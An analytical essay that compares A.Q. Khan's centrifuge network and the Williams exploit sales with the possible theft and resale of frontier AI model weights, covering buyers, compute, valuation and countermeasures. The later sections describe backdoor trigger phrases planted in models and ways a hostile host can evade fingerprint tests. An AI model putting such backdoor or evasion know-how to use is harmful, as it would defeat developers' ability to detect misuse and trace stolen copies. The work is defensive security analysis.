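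Williams admitted stealing eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The thefts ran from April 2022 to August 2025, according to a release with the same title from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identifies the buyer as Operation Zero, which advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government, among others.

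Williams's position made the thefts easy. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which protected it from foreign hackers, but Williams had "super user" access and could see all the activity and data on the network, including the tools. He copied the tools onto a portable drive in Washington and Sydney and removed anything that identified him or the company before sending them on. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article based largely on court filings, describes his access and double life in detail.

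Operation Zero advertised, so Williams did not need a broker like Tahir to find him a customer. In September 2023 it announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for certain phone exploits. That December Williams signed a contract to sell one tool for $2 million, which was within that range. Prosecutors say he chose Operation Zero because it paid the most.

The two sides didn't have to trust each other much either. Williams signed his contracts as "John Taylor", and it isn't clear whether Operation Zero knew who he was. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), the contracts promised a first payment once the buyer had confirmed that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. Iran had received defective centrifuges from Khan's network, and Iraq had suspected a trap. A buyer who can test an anonymous seller's goods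 within days has less reason to fear either.

Some of the money was for advice, since an exploit can stop working when the maker updates the target software. In one contract, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. He could do this from home, whereas Khan's network had to bring Libyans abroad for training.

The eight contracts were worth about $4 million. Williams had received about $1.3 million of this when the FBI caught him, and had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period. He told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial pressure. Prosecutors answered that any money troubles came from his taste for luxury, and there was ample evidence of that, including more than $700,000 spent on holidays. His lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products and not classified, and that Williams had picked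 those he thought "least likely to create harm". But Williams had no control over who used them after the sale, and he learned this while he was still selling.

Williams noticed that a broker in South Korea was using code he had sold to Operation Zero, and he then sold Operation Zero at least one more tool. According to MeriTalk, the US Treasury later said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The Treasury did not name the user. This resale is closer to Khan's business than Williams's own crime was, because a company in one country was reselling secrets stolen from another.

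Resale also exposed the theft. In October 2024, two and a half years after the first contract, the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its products. Trenchant confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling a component of one of its tools, and began an internal investigation overseen by Williams. The investigation concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, and the company later dismissed one of his subordinates, who has denied taking anything. Khan's guards had reported to Khan, and Trenchant made a similar mistake with less excuse, because it already knew that something was missing.

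The FBI ran its own inquiry. In June 2025 Williams signed a contract to sell an eighth tool for $500,000 and sent the buyer the code, days before his first interview with agents. At that interview, on 2 July, he described the easiest way for an insider to have taken the code, which was the method he had used. On 6 August the agents showed him his contracts and the receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, and he confessed.

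The loss is hard to estimate. The Justice Department puts it at $35 million, a figure that seems to have come from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools alone were worth about that much. One of those two was the first tool he sold, for an initial price of $240,000. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million on top of the $1.3 million he had already agreed to pay, less than a third of what prosecutors had asked for. Zero Day reported no public explanation for the amount, and the evidence on losses was sealed. By either figure, he sold the tools for a small fraction of the loss. He could accept such low prices because, like Khan with the European centrifuge designs, he had not paid to develop what he was selling.

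In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to seven years and three months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years, and the two counts to which he pleaded guilty carried up to ten years each (Insurance Journal, 2025). His sentence is still much longer than the time the Tinners or Lerch spent in custody for helping to build a uranium enrichment plant. The evidence was also much simpler, since a single country's prosecutors had one defendant, signed contracts and a confession. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner and several associates on the day of the sentence. The sanctions make it harder for the company to do business but cannot recover the tools.

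### Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes how a kit of 23 exploits spread from user to user. The exploits worked on iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. In February 2025 Google's researchers captured parts of the kit in use by a customer of a commercial surveillance company. That summer they found it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against selected visitors. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone used to visit them and searched the phone for access to cryptocurrency.

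Coruna therefore had at least three users within about a year, each using it less selectively than the last. Google could not tell how it had passed between them, but thought the pattern suggested an active market in "second hand" exploits. The kit could also have spread without a sale, because an attack sends a copy of the exploit to the target phone, where a skilled victim or rival can capture it. Google's researchers captured only parts of the first user's kit this way. The criminals, however, had a test version, which they once deployed by mistake and which revealed the developers' internal code names. That is easier to explain if someone had passed on the developers' own copy than if the criminals had captured it from an attack.

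The kit was probably made by a well-funded professional team. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, compared the kit's code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign disclosed in 2023 that had targeted dozens of its employees. Kaspersky concluded that the same author wrote the core exploits in both, and that the developers kept updating them after the campaign became public. The security firm iVerify found similarities between the kit and earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google noted that the developers documented their work in fluent English.

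Some press reports have connected Coruna with Trenchant. The suspicion is reasonable, since Trenchant makes this kind of tool for the American government and its general manager was selling such tools to Russia when Coruna's developers were still updating it, but the link has not been established. Google named neither Trenchant nor Williams, and Kaspersky named no developer. Prosecutors have never disclosed what Williams's eight tools were designed to attack, so there is no public evidence that any of them worked on iPhones. Other companies make iPhone exploits too, and Google first saw Coruna with a surveillance company's customer, which has no obvious connection to Operation Zero. Coruna is good evidence that such tools spread, but it would show what happened to some of the stolen tools only if the link were proved.

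Apple has fixed the flaws that Coruna uses, and Google found that the kit does not work against the latest iPhone software. It is still useful to criminals because many people do not update their phones. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, describe a group that bought online advertisements to lead iPhone users to pages carrying Coruna and other kits, none of which the group had written. Between May and November 2026, the researchers linked more than 480 advertising domains to the group, which had targeted people in over 47 countries.

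### How the cases compare

| Case | Known participants | Time before investigators noticed | What they could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan network's centrifuge sales | More than 50 key people | About 13 years | Most of Libya's equipment, but not all the missing shipments |
| Advanced bomb designs | The three Tinners, probably Khan, and an unknown number of others | Unknown | The seized copies |
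| Williams's exploits | Williams and the buyer's staff | About two and a half years | No sign that any copies were recovered |
| Coruna | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing, though updates protect newer software |

Selling digital goods required far fewer accomplices. Khan needed dozens of suppliers, which gave the CIA a way to infiltrate his network. Williams had no known accomplice at Trenchant, so no one inside the company could have informed on him. The only outsiders who knew about the sales were his buyers in Russia.

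The FBI learned of Williams's thefts far sooner than any agency understood what Khan was doing, although a digital sale might be expected to be harder to detect. This is only weak evidence that digital thefts usually come to light quickly. The FBI noticed because the buyer, or someone after it, offered the tools for sale again. If Operation Zero had sold only to a Russian intelligence agency that kept the tools for its own use, Williams might still be running Trenchant. The comparison also leaves out undiscovered sales. That matters more for files than for centrifuges, because a country that buys centrifuges eventually has to build a plant for them, which others may notice.

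Recovery looks hardest in the digital cases, because investigators who seize a file can never be sure they have every copy. Other obstacles limited the harm from both bomb designs and software exploits. A buyer of bomb designs still needs highly enriched uranium. An exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, so a company that discovers a theft can still reduce the harm if it finds out what was taken. Both obstacles would be weaker for stolen model weights.

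## Whether insiders could sell stolen AI weights and who would buy

No government or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights, and there is no public record of anyone selling a stolen copy. The clearest known leak happened in 2023, when Meta shared a model with researchers and someone posted the file online for free.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. A state with stolen weights would want to keep quiet, and a company that had lost them would be embarrassed to admit it. Trenchant, the maker of hacking tools, took two and a half years to learn that its products were on sale. A state could probably also steal the weights itself. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that security assessments placed both companies below Level 3 on a scale devised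 by RAND. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and the scale has two higher levels for attacks by capable states. The assessments found weak security, which does not show that anyone has broken in.

### What distillation can replace

The closest thing on the public record to a sale of stolen weights is distillation, which is sometimes called model theft although it does not involve the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged, for example, that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025 to build its own Kimi models. A Chinese embassy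 spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. The evidence on the North Korean centrifuge deals similarly supports the conclusion that Pakistani officials knew about them.

Distillation already has brokers. American companies block users in China, so a grey market of "transfer stations" passes along those users' questions and hides where they came from, much as Dubai trading companies hid the buyers of centrifuge parts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the American think tank CNAS, describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with a new account replacing each one a provider closed.

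It is hard to tell how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. CNAS cites Anthropic's count of more than 16 million exchanges by three of them, which an outside researcher put at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, an important part of the training data for DeepSeek's R1 model came to only about 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that competitive firms probably wouldn't go to this trouble if it didn't help them, but concedes that outsiders can't separate the effect of distillation from that of the firms' own work. The agencies were much more confident. In a passage that CyberScoop quoted, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

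A company that can distil a model has less reason to steal it. If the company then publishes its own weights, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have done, others also have less reason to buy stolen ones. But the distiller must still train a model, which takes far more computing power than running one, and the copy may be worse than the original. Most importantly, distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query. If a developer keeps a model for internal use, outsiders can't copy it without stealing the weights or getting into the developer's systems.

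### The two chains link by link

| Link | Khan network | Resale of stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Khan ran the laboratory and could release drawings and machines | Operators who stole the file, or engineers who run it |
| Copying | Easy for drawings, but each centrifuge had about 100 parts to make | An identical copy in minutes or hours |
| Accomplices | More than 50 key people | Possibly none besides the buyer |
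| Delivery | Ships, aircraft and false certificates | A portable disk or an internet connection |
| Support | Years of training and troubleshooting | Software, settings and some early help |
| Equipment | Thousands of centrifuges and a supply of UF6 | One or more servers with AI chips |

A state would have its best chance of stopping a sale by restricting access to the weights, because every later step is much easier than it was for Khan. The number of people who could copy the file would depend on how the state used it. An intelligence service that kept the model on one isolated system might need to give only a handful of administrators access to the weights. But a state would probably steal a frontier model to use it widely, in military research, hacking and its own AI industry. Each new site would need people to install and maintain the model, and some of them would be contractors.

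Most users would type questions into a program, as the public does, and never handle the weights themselves. They could sell the model's answers but not the weights. The people to worry about are the smaller number who can read the storage that holds the model. Peter Williams had this kind of access at Trenchant and had no known accomplice there.

Pakistan let Khan avoid customs and audits because his job was to smuggle parts. A state running stolen weights in its own data centres would have less need to exempt anyone from searches, so it could watch its insiders more closely than Pakistan watched Khan. But it might not want to keep an accurate record of who held copies if that record could later prove the theft.

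A seller of weights would also have less support to sell than Khan's network did. The buyer would need the program that runs the model and some details of how the model's parts fit together. If a careless seller left out a small file, the rest could be useless until somebody worked out what was missing, but a competent engineer would find this a much smaller problem than Libya's trouble with its centrifuges. The buyer would get no later improvements from the developer, so a long relationship with the seller would make sense only if the seller could keep supplying newer models.

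### Moving the file and running it

Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would send it in about 2.2 hours. A seller who used only a tenth of that speed to avoid attention would still finish within a day.

Real files can be larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At one byte per parameter, the file would take a little over six hours to send. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, which halves the file but usually reduces quality somewhat. The leading American developers keep the sizes of their closed models secret, but even a file ten times larger than the trillion-parameter example would fit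 on a few ordinary disks.

Running the model at a useful speed takes more specialised equipment. The weights have to fit in the memory of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation, with room left for the text the model is working on. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin accelerators each have 288 gigabytes of memory. Four would barely hold the trillion-parameter model, while a standard server with eight would have more than half its memory free. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need two such servers.

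Older chips would also work. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the smaller model, and two eight-chip servers would run it. A buyer could also use the ordinary memory of a large server, but each answer would take much longer.

Libya's centrifuge plant needed about a million parts, but a buyer of stolen weights could start with a single eight-chip server, which would cost several hundred thousand dollars. That server might support a team of hackers or a few dozen scientists, though it could not match the thousands of copies that a leading AI company runs at once. A state that wanted the model to speed up its own AI research would need many more chips, both to run the model and to run experiments.

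American export controls therefore matter a great deal to anyone training a frontier model, but much less to a buyer who needs only one server. CNAS writes that the controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, which China tries to make up by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely and making its own. Eight chips are enough for one server. They are easy to hide, and the buyer could still afford them if a smuggler charged several times the normal price. Renting foreign computers is cheaper, but the buyer would have to put a stolen file on somebody else's machines, where the owner could cut off access or report it.

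The controls may create brokers that a sale of weights would not otherwise need. A state that depends on smuggled accelerators will have dealers who know how to get them and which other customers want them. If one of those dealers met an engineer with a copy of the weights, the two could offer the model and the computers together. Khan's export business grew out of Pakistan's purchasing in much the same way. There is no public evidence that a chip smuggler has tried this.

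### What a copy would be worth

Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests that other states might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model. This is a guess that no known sale supports, and Banerjee immediately gives three reasons to doubt it.

One is competition from open-weight models. If a free model is only a couple of months behind the frontier, the buyer is paying for those months. Banerjee also thinks that buyers could not earn much by selling the public access to a stolen model. A country such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and if the stolen model had not yet been released, its developer could release it and undercut the thief. Finally, weights give away the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. (A model trained on the company's internal documents might disclose some trade secrets if questioned, but a thief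 who got as far as the weights has probably taken the documents too.)

The effect of free competition is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose the value of a copy to a buyer is:

**monthly advantage over the best free model × months until a free model catches up − set-up cost**

If the advantage is worth $5 million a month and set-up costs $2 million, the copy is worth $28 million if a free model catches up after six months and $88 million if that takes 18 months. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they are the most the buyer should pay. A seller with no other offers might accept much less.

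Two sources measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind at release. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

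If the buyer gains the same invented $5 million a month, a copy is worth $13 million with a three-month lead and $18 million with a four-month lead. For a copy with a three-month lead to be worth Banerjee's $100 million, the buyer would have to gain $34 million a month.

The lead also starts to shrink before the buyer has the file. If the theft, the search for a customer and the installation took two months of a three-month lead, only $3 million of value would remain. Khan did not have to hurry, because his stolen drawings were still worth buying after twelve years. An insider with a model that is already public would have to find a buyer within weeks and would have little time to be careful.

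Buyers can also cheaply rent access to a model instead of installing one. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot sells access to that model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October, one independent tester scored it 55, behind only Opus at 58 and ahead of three leading closed models at 53. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since surpassed all of these models.

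These indexes may understate what a stolen model offers. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, because developers can train for a public test, sometimes without meaning to. A lag of eight to ten months would raise the illustrative value to between $38 million and $48 million.

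A general score can also hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not mean that they could break into any company's network. But AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which is close to what someone holding the weights could arrange.

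A buyer who wanted to break into networks like this one would get a great deal from a model that always succeeded and nothing from one that always failed, even if the two were only months apart. AISI has not yet reported how other developers' models do on this network, so it isn't known whether a free model could solve it. The open-weight competition that Banerjee describes might not lower the price for such a buyer at all until a free model succeeded as reliably.

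Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Raschka's index cannot include these models, so the 93-day gap is between free models and public ones. The gap between free models and the best ones in existence must be longer, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

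The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of unreleased models is the real danger to American interests. Banerjee reaches a similar view by considering what a stolen model would be worth. If a company had a model that made AI research five times faster and kept it for its own use, a rival state that stole it could speed up its own research and might catch up. The stolen copy could then be worth far more than $100 million, but only to a state with enough chips and researchers to use it for AI research.

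Mills reports that employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some misuse, but it could also raise the price of stolen copies. Outsiders could not distil a model they could not query, so free rivals would probably take longer to catch up. In the illustration, that extends the buyer's lead from six months towards 18. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company has delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

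### Fakes, traps and second-hand copies

A buyer would want proof before paying. The seller could offer to answer test questions, but that proves little if the public can already use the model, because a fraudster could pass the questions to the developer's service and return the answers. An unreleased model would be easier to demonstrate because the seller could use it to solve a problem that no public model can, though the buyer would need an expert to choose the problem.

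A buyer who has the file could test it in an afternoon by running it offline and comparing it with the best free models. But the buyer would then have a working copy and could refuse to pay. Williams accepted payment in instalments for his exploits, but this would protect a seller of weights less well, because an exploit may need updating, while weights keep running without the seller's help.

A working model could still have been sabotaged. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. This would help the developer recognise a stolen copy, but a hidden trigger could also make the model write faulty code or give bad advice. The buyer might fear that the American developer or the state that stole the model had added one. Further training might remove it, but a buyer who doesn't know the phrase would struggle to check. This matters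 most to a state that wants the model for weapons work, whereas a criminal who needs it to write convincing emails can see whether they are any good.

The seller could also be an intelligence officer setting a trap. Iraq feared this when it received Khan's offer, and an offer of stolen weights would be at least as easy to stage, because the officer could use a renamed open-weight model as bait. A sensible buyer would therefore prefer an insider it had found and investigated itself to a stranger who advertised.

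Anyone who buys genuine weights can copy and resell them. The original seller cannot credibly promise exclusivity, because the buyer cannot check how many other copies exist.

A buyer who expects the model to be on sale elsewhere within weeks should offer less or wait for the price to fall. The seller should try to sell to several buyers quickly, before any of them starts reselling it. Both reactions would spread the model faster and might end with someone giving it away. Buyers, especially states, that want an advantage over rivals have a good reason not to resell the model, but those that want only money have little reason to hold back, and the original seller could not stop them, as Williams found.

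### Sanctioned states

Iran, North Korea and Russia are the most plausible buyers. American AI companies do not offer their models there, and all three states could use an unrestricted one for hacking, military planning or weapons research. Breaking into foreign networks takes much less hardware than speeding up AI research, so a state could have reason to buy even if it is not in the race to build advanced AI. Banerjee assumes that only countries in that race would buy, which makes sense if the main benefit is faster AI research.

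These states could afford it. Libya bought a centrifuge plant from the Khan network for about as much as Banerjee's suggested price, and the plant never ran. But a state that can download a free model would probably want proof that the stolen one could do more. An unreleased model that could reliably break into defended networks would probably be worth the trouble, but a public model three months ahead of the free one might not be.

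Chip controls would not stop any of the three from running a few copies, but they would limit larger uses. North Korea might profit greatly from a server or two, because its hackers already steal cryptocurrency and could choose a few rich targets. It could do much less with a model whose main advantage was in AI research. Russia has more engineers and computers, so it could use a copy more widely.

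These states' strongest advantage over other buyers is their contacts. Their intelligence services exist partly to find people with access and offer them money, so they would need no broker. A sale might look like ordinary espionage, in which an officer recruits an engineer and pays in instalments. Williams sold for far less than his employer lost, and the price of model weights could likewise be far below $100 million, since the engineer would probably compare the offer with a salary rather than with the model's value.

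The state that stole the weights might also choose to share them with an ally. Outsiders could find it very hard to distinguish this from an insider sale, as they still do with Khan's deals with North Korea.

### Criminals

Criminal groups could commit fraud, extort victims and steal cryptocurrency with a model that is good at hacking and will not refuse, and they would see the return within days. AISI reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against its hardest network cost $168, so even a small ransom would cover many failed attempts.

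Free models already do some of this work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which Z.AI's GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A group that can do this with a free download has little reason to spend millions on a slightly better model. It might pay for one that could move through a well-protected network on its own, and it would weigh the price against the extra thefts it could expect.

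The largest criminal groups could probably raise several million dollars but not $100 million for an unproven file. They could buy a server through a front company or rent one with false papers. Some could also hijack other people's computers, though a large cluster of accelerators running at full speed would be conspicuous.

Making contact with a seller would be harder for criminals than for a foreign intelligence service, but not impossible. Brokers who buy exploits already deal with insiders and anonymous sellers, and one of them could start trading stolen weights without having to learn much. Criminals might also buy from an earlier customer after the price had fallen. They would then quickly resell copies, because they would gain little from keeping the model exclusive and other groups would pay for it.

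### Groups that want to kill many people

A terrorist group might want a model without safeguards more than any other buyer would, because public models are trained to refuse to help with biological and chemical weapons. But most such groups are poor, and few have people who could install and run a very large model. Renting a server would partly make up for a lack of hardware, but it would leave a record.

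The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the main historical reason for concern. It had scientists and a lot of money, and in 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Its earlier attempt to use anthrax failed partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. An expert adviser could have warned it, and a capable model might help a similar group correct such mistakes. That group would need far less equipment than an enrichment plant requires, but it would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work safely. Tacit knowledge matters in that work, as it does with centrifuges.

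An insider who wanted money would have little reason to sell to a group that planned to kill civilians. The group would probably pay less than a state, and helping it could bring a much harsher punishment than selling to a friendly government. The insider might also have moral objections, since many people who would sell a secret for money would not help carry out a massacre. These concerns would matter less to someone who shared the group's beliefs. Such a person might also reach the group without a broker, as the two retired Pakistani scientists who met Osama bin Laden did.

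Direct sales to terrorists therefore look unlikely, but a terrorist group might get the weights after others had bought and resold them. By then the weights might be cheap, or somebody might have posted them online, and the original seller's scruples would no longer matter. Free models might also have caught up in general ability, but the stolen weights would still be dangerous if they contained knowledge of biology that developers of free models had deliberately left out.

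## How the resale of stolen weights could be prevented or detected

Once an engineer has copied a model's weights onto a disk, little work remains to sell them, so preventing the sale requires stopping the copying or discovering it very soon afterwards. The state that stole the weights is best placed to stop the copying. The company that trained the model might recognise a stolen copy from its answers, and other governments can monitor the people, money and chips involved in a sale.

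### What the state that stole the weights could do

The simplest measure is to keep few copies. The state would hold the weights in one or two data centres, and everyone else would use the model through a program that sends it questions and returns its answers. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole file, so an organisation can put "copy-resistant interfaces" between its staff and the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests confining weights to a few sites, so that states can check on each other. A state with two copies would at least know how many there should be, whereas nobody outside Khan's laboratory, KRL, kept count of its drawings, used machines and surplus parts.

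Encryption could make stolen copies of the weights useless. The state would store the weights encrypted and keep the decryption key in security hardware inside particular servers. That hardware would release the key only to approved software on the same machine. Someone who took the disk home would be unable to read the weights, whereas Khan's drawings were readable wherever he took them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes similar hardware protection for AI companies.

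A state that stole weights would have two extra difficulties with encryption. The operators who stole the file would have held it before anyone locked it to a machine, so the state would have to make sure they had kept no copies. The best AI chips are also American, so the state would have to rely on security features designed in the country it had stolen from, or build its own.

Under a two-person rule, each of two people holds part of the key and neither can open the store alone. At KRL, Khan could release machines on his own authority, and the guards reported to him. The rule works only if the two people are independent. Khan had loyal subordinates, and the rule would hardly restrict a director who could choose one of them as the second keyholder. If the two came from different organisations, such as the data centre and the security service, a keyholder who wanted to steal the weights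 would have to propose a serious crime to a near-stranger.

An outside body could audit the people with access. KRL was never audited, and Trenchant, the maker of hacking tools, let Peter Williams oversee the inquiry into his own thefts. Useful auditors would keep their own record of who accessed the stored weights and how much data left storage, and would report to someone above the head of the programme. They could also put a different hidden mark in each site's copy, so that a copy found abroad could be traced to its site. An audit may come too late to stop a sale, but an engineer who expects the auditors to trace the leak is less likely to attempt one.

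### Whether it would do better than Pakistan

Wide use of the model would undermine all four measures. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is running, notes that models in service run on rented chips, in shared data centres and at scattered sites. The same unchanged file serves millions of requests, so an insider who misses one chance to copy it will get others. Every new site adds administrators. A state short of chips would probably be less choosy about where it ran the model.

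The need for secrecy would also make it harder for a state to deter resale by punishing sellers. Banerjee thinks a state would suffer diplomatically if the world learned that it had stolen an American frontier model, and putting an engineer on public trial for selling the weights would confirm the theft. Pakistan had a similar problem in 2004 and pardoned Khan. A more repressive government could punish a seller in secret, but that would deter other engineers only if they heard about it.

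A thief state would probably still be more careful than Pakistan was. Pakistan lost little when Khan sold its obsolete P-1s to Iran, whereas a state that had stolen a frontier model would lose part of its advantage with every copy sold. It could also search its engineers and automatically record who accessed the weights. Its intelligence service would also know how such a theft works, having just carried one out.

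But enrichment was Pakistan's most important secret too, and its leaders kept Khan in his post through years of warnings because they needed him. The few engineers who could keep a stolen model running might be just as hard to discipline. A state that got the model for the price of a hacking operation might also value it less than the company that paid to train it does, and might guard it less closely as free models caught up.

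A state that stole weights would probably guard them better than Pakistan guarded its centrifuges if it kept them in one small hacking or research unit. It would lose most of that advantage if it gave them to its whole AI industry. It would also need much tighter security than Pakistan had just to match Pakistan's record, because Khan's exports required years of shipments, any of which a competent inspector could have stopped, while someone could copy weights out in an afternoon.

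### Recognising a stolen model by its answers

A fingerprint is a feature of a model's behaviour that its developer can test for and that other models don't share. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fingerprints that developers find in a finished model from those they plant by changing the weights. A planted fingerprint might be a secret question to which the model gives an unlikely answer, and Banerjee's trigger phrase is an example. To test for either kind, the developer questions the suspect model and compares its answers with the original's.

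Comparing models' answers has already exposed at least one openly released model as a derivative of another. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V published it without saying that they had derived it from someone else's model. Outsiders compared the two, and the scrutiny led to Llama3-V's withdrawal. This was an easy case because the makers weren't hiding the model and anyone could query it.

Someone who buys stolen weights will often train them further or compress them to fit on fewer chips, and either change could make the model's fingerprint harder to recognise. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested a fingerprinting method on altered versions of five open models. Using only the models' answers, the method recognised 87 to 96 per cent of the versions that had been trained further and 81 to 98 per cent of the compressed ones. It wrongly matched at most 1.5 per cent of unrelated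 models.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require the developer to plant anything in advance. A model tends to memorize the last examples in its training best, and the developer knows the random order in which the examples were used. If how well a suspect model has memorized those examples follows that order, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers tested the method on more than 40 models made by further training open models. For all but six, the probability of so strong a match arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less.

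Planted fingerprints can be durable too. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their fingerprints after further training on general instructions and on medical conversations. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) hides the mark in how a model words its conclusions on certain subjects. Its researchers report that they could still detect the mark in a second model distilled from the first, so the method might also help a developer prove that another model was distilled from its own.

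The first two of these studies used models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to large modern models, which can have a trillion or more. A bigger problem is that most tests rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes another method, explicitly excludes hosts who adapt the model to evade the test. Nasery and colleagues found that a hostile host could defeat ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful to ordinary customers. For eight of those schemes, the host could evade the test on every question.

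Newer fingerprints are designed to be harder to attack. *iSeal* (2025) uses one that should respond only to someone with the developer's secret key, so that a thief can't find it by experimenting and then train it away. But the developer must still be able to query the model. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which a thief offers the stolen model as an online service that the owner can query. A hacking unit that runs the model on its own server offers no such service. Fingerprinting therefore works best against a thief who sells public access, which Banerjee considers a poor way to make money from stolen weights.

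Even if someone uses a stolen model privately, the text it produces might reveal which model it is. The study of training order also considers whether a developer could identify a model from text alone. If that worked on a frontier model, investigators could test phishing emails or attack code left on a victim's network. They would first have to suspect that a stolen model had written them, and the user might defeat the test by editing the text.

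Investigators who obtained the weights file would have better evidence. *SELF* (2025) describes a way to compute a fingerprint directly from the weights. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model's fingerprint still closely resembled the original's after further training had badly degraded its performance. The IAEA similarly used uranium dust on Iran's centrifuges to help show where they had come from, once inspectors had access to them. Fingerprints are likely to be more useful for proving whose model a recovered copy is than for finding the copy.

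### Informants, payments, chips and sanctions

Informants are probably the best way for other governments to learn of a private sale. The CIA got inside Khan's network by recruiting the Tinners and setting up companies that posed as suppliers. A seller of weights might have no suppliers or accomplices, but people in the buyer's organisation would know about the sale, because they would have to decide the model was worth buying and then install it.

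Intelligence officers could also pose as buyers or sellers of stolen weights. A few well-publicised fake offers might deter more real traders than they caught. This would work better against criminals and engineers acting alone than against a foreign intelligence service that had recruited its own source.

Payment records are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Libya's money went through accounts in several countries, and investigators reconstructed most of its route after the network had collapsed. The FBI already suspected Williams when it showed him his cryptocurrency receipts. A price of a few million dollars would be small enough to hide, and a state buyer could pay partly with a house or a job abroad. The state that stole the weights has a better chance of noticing a payment because it can inspect its own engineers' finances, but it has to be willing to act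 on what it finds. Pakistani investigators found $8 million in Khan's accounts in 2000, but he stayed in charge of KRL until the following March.

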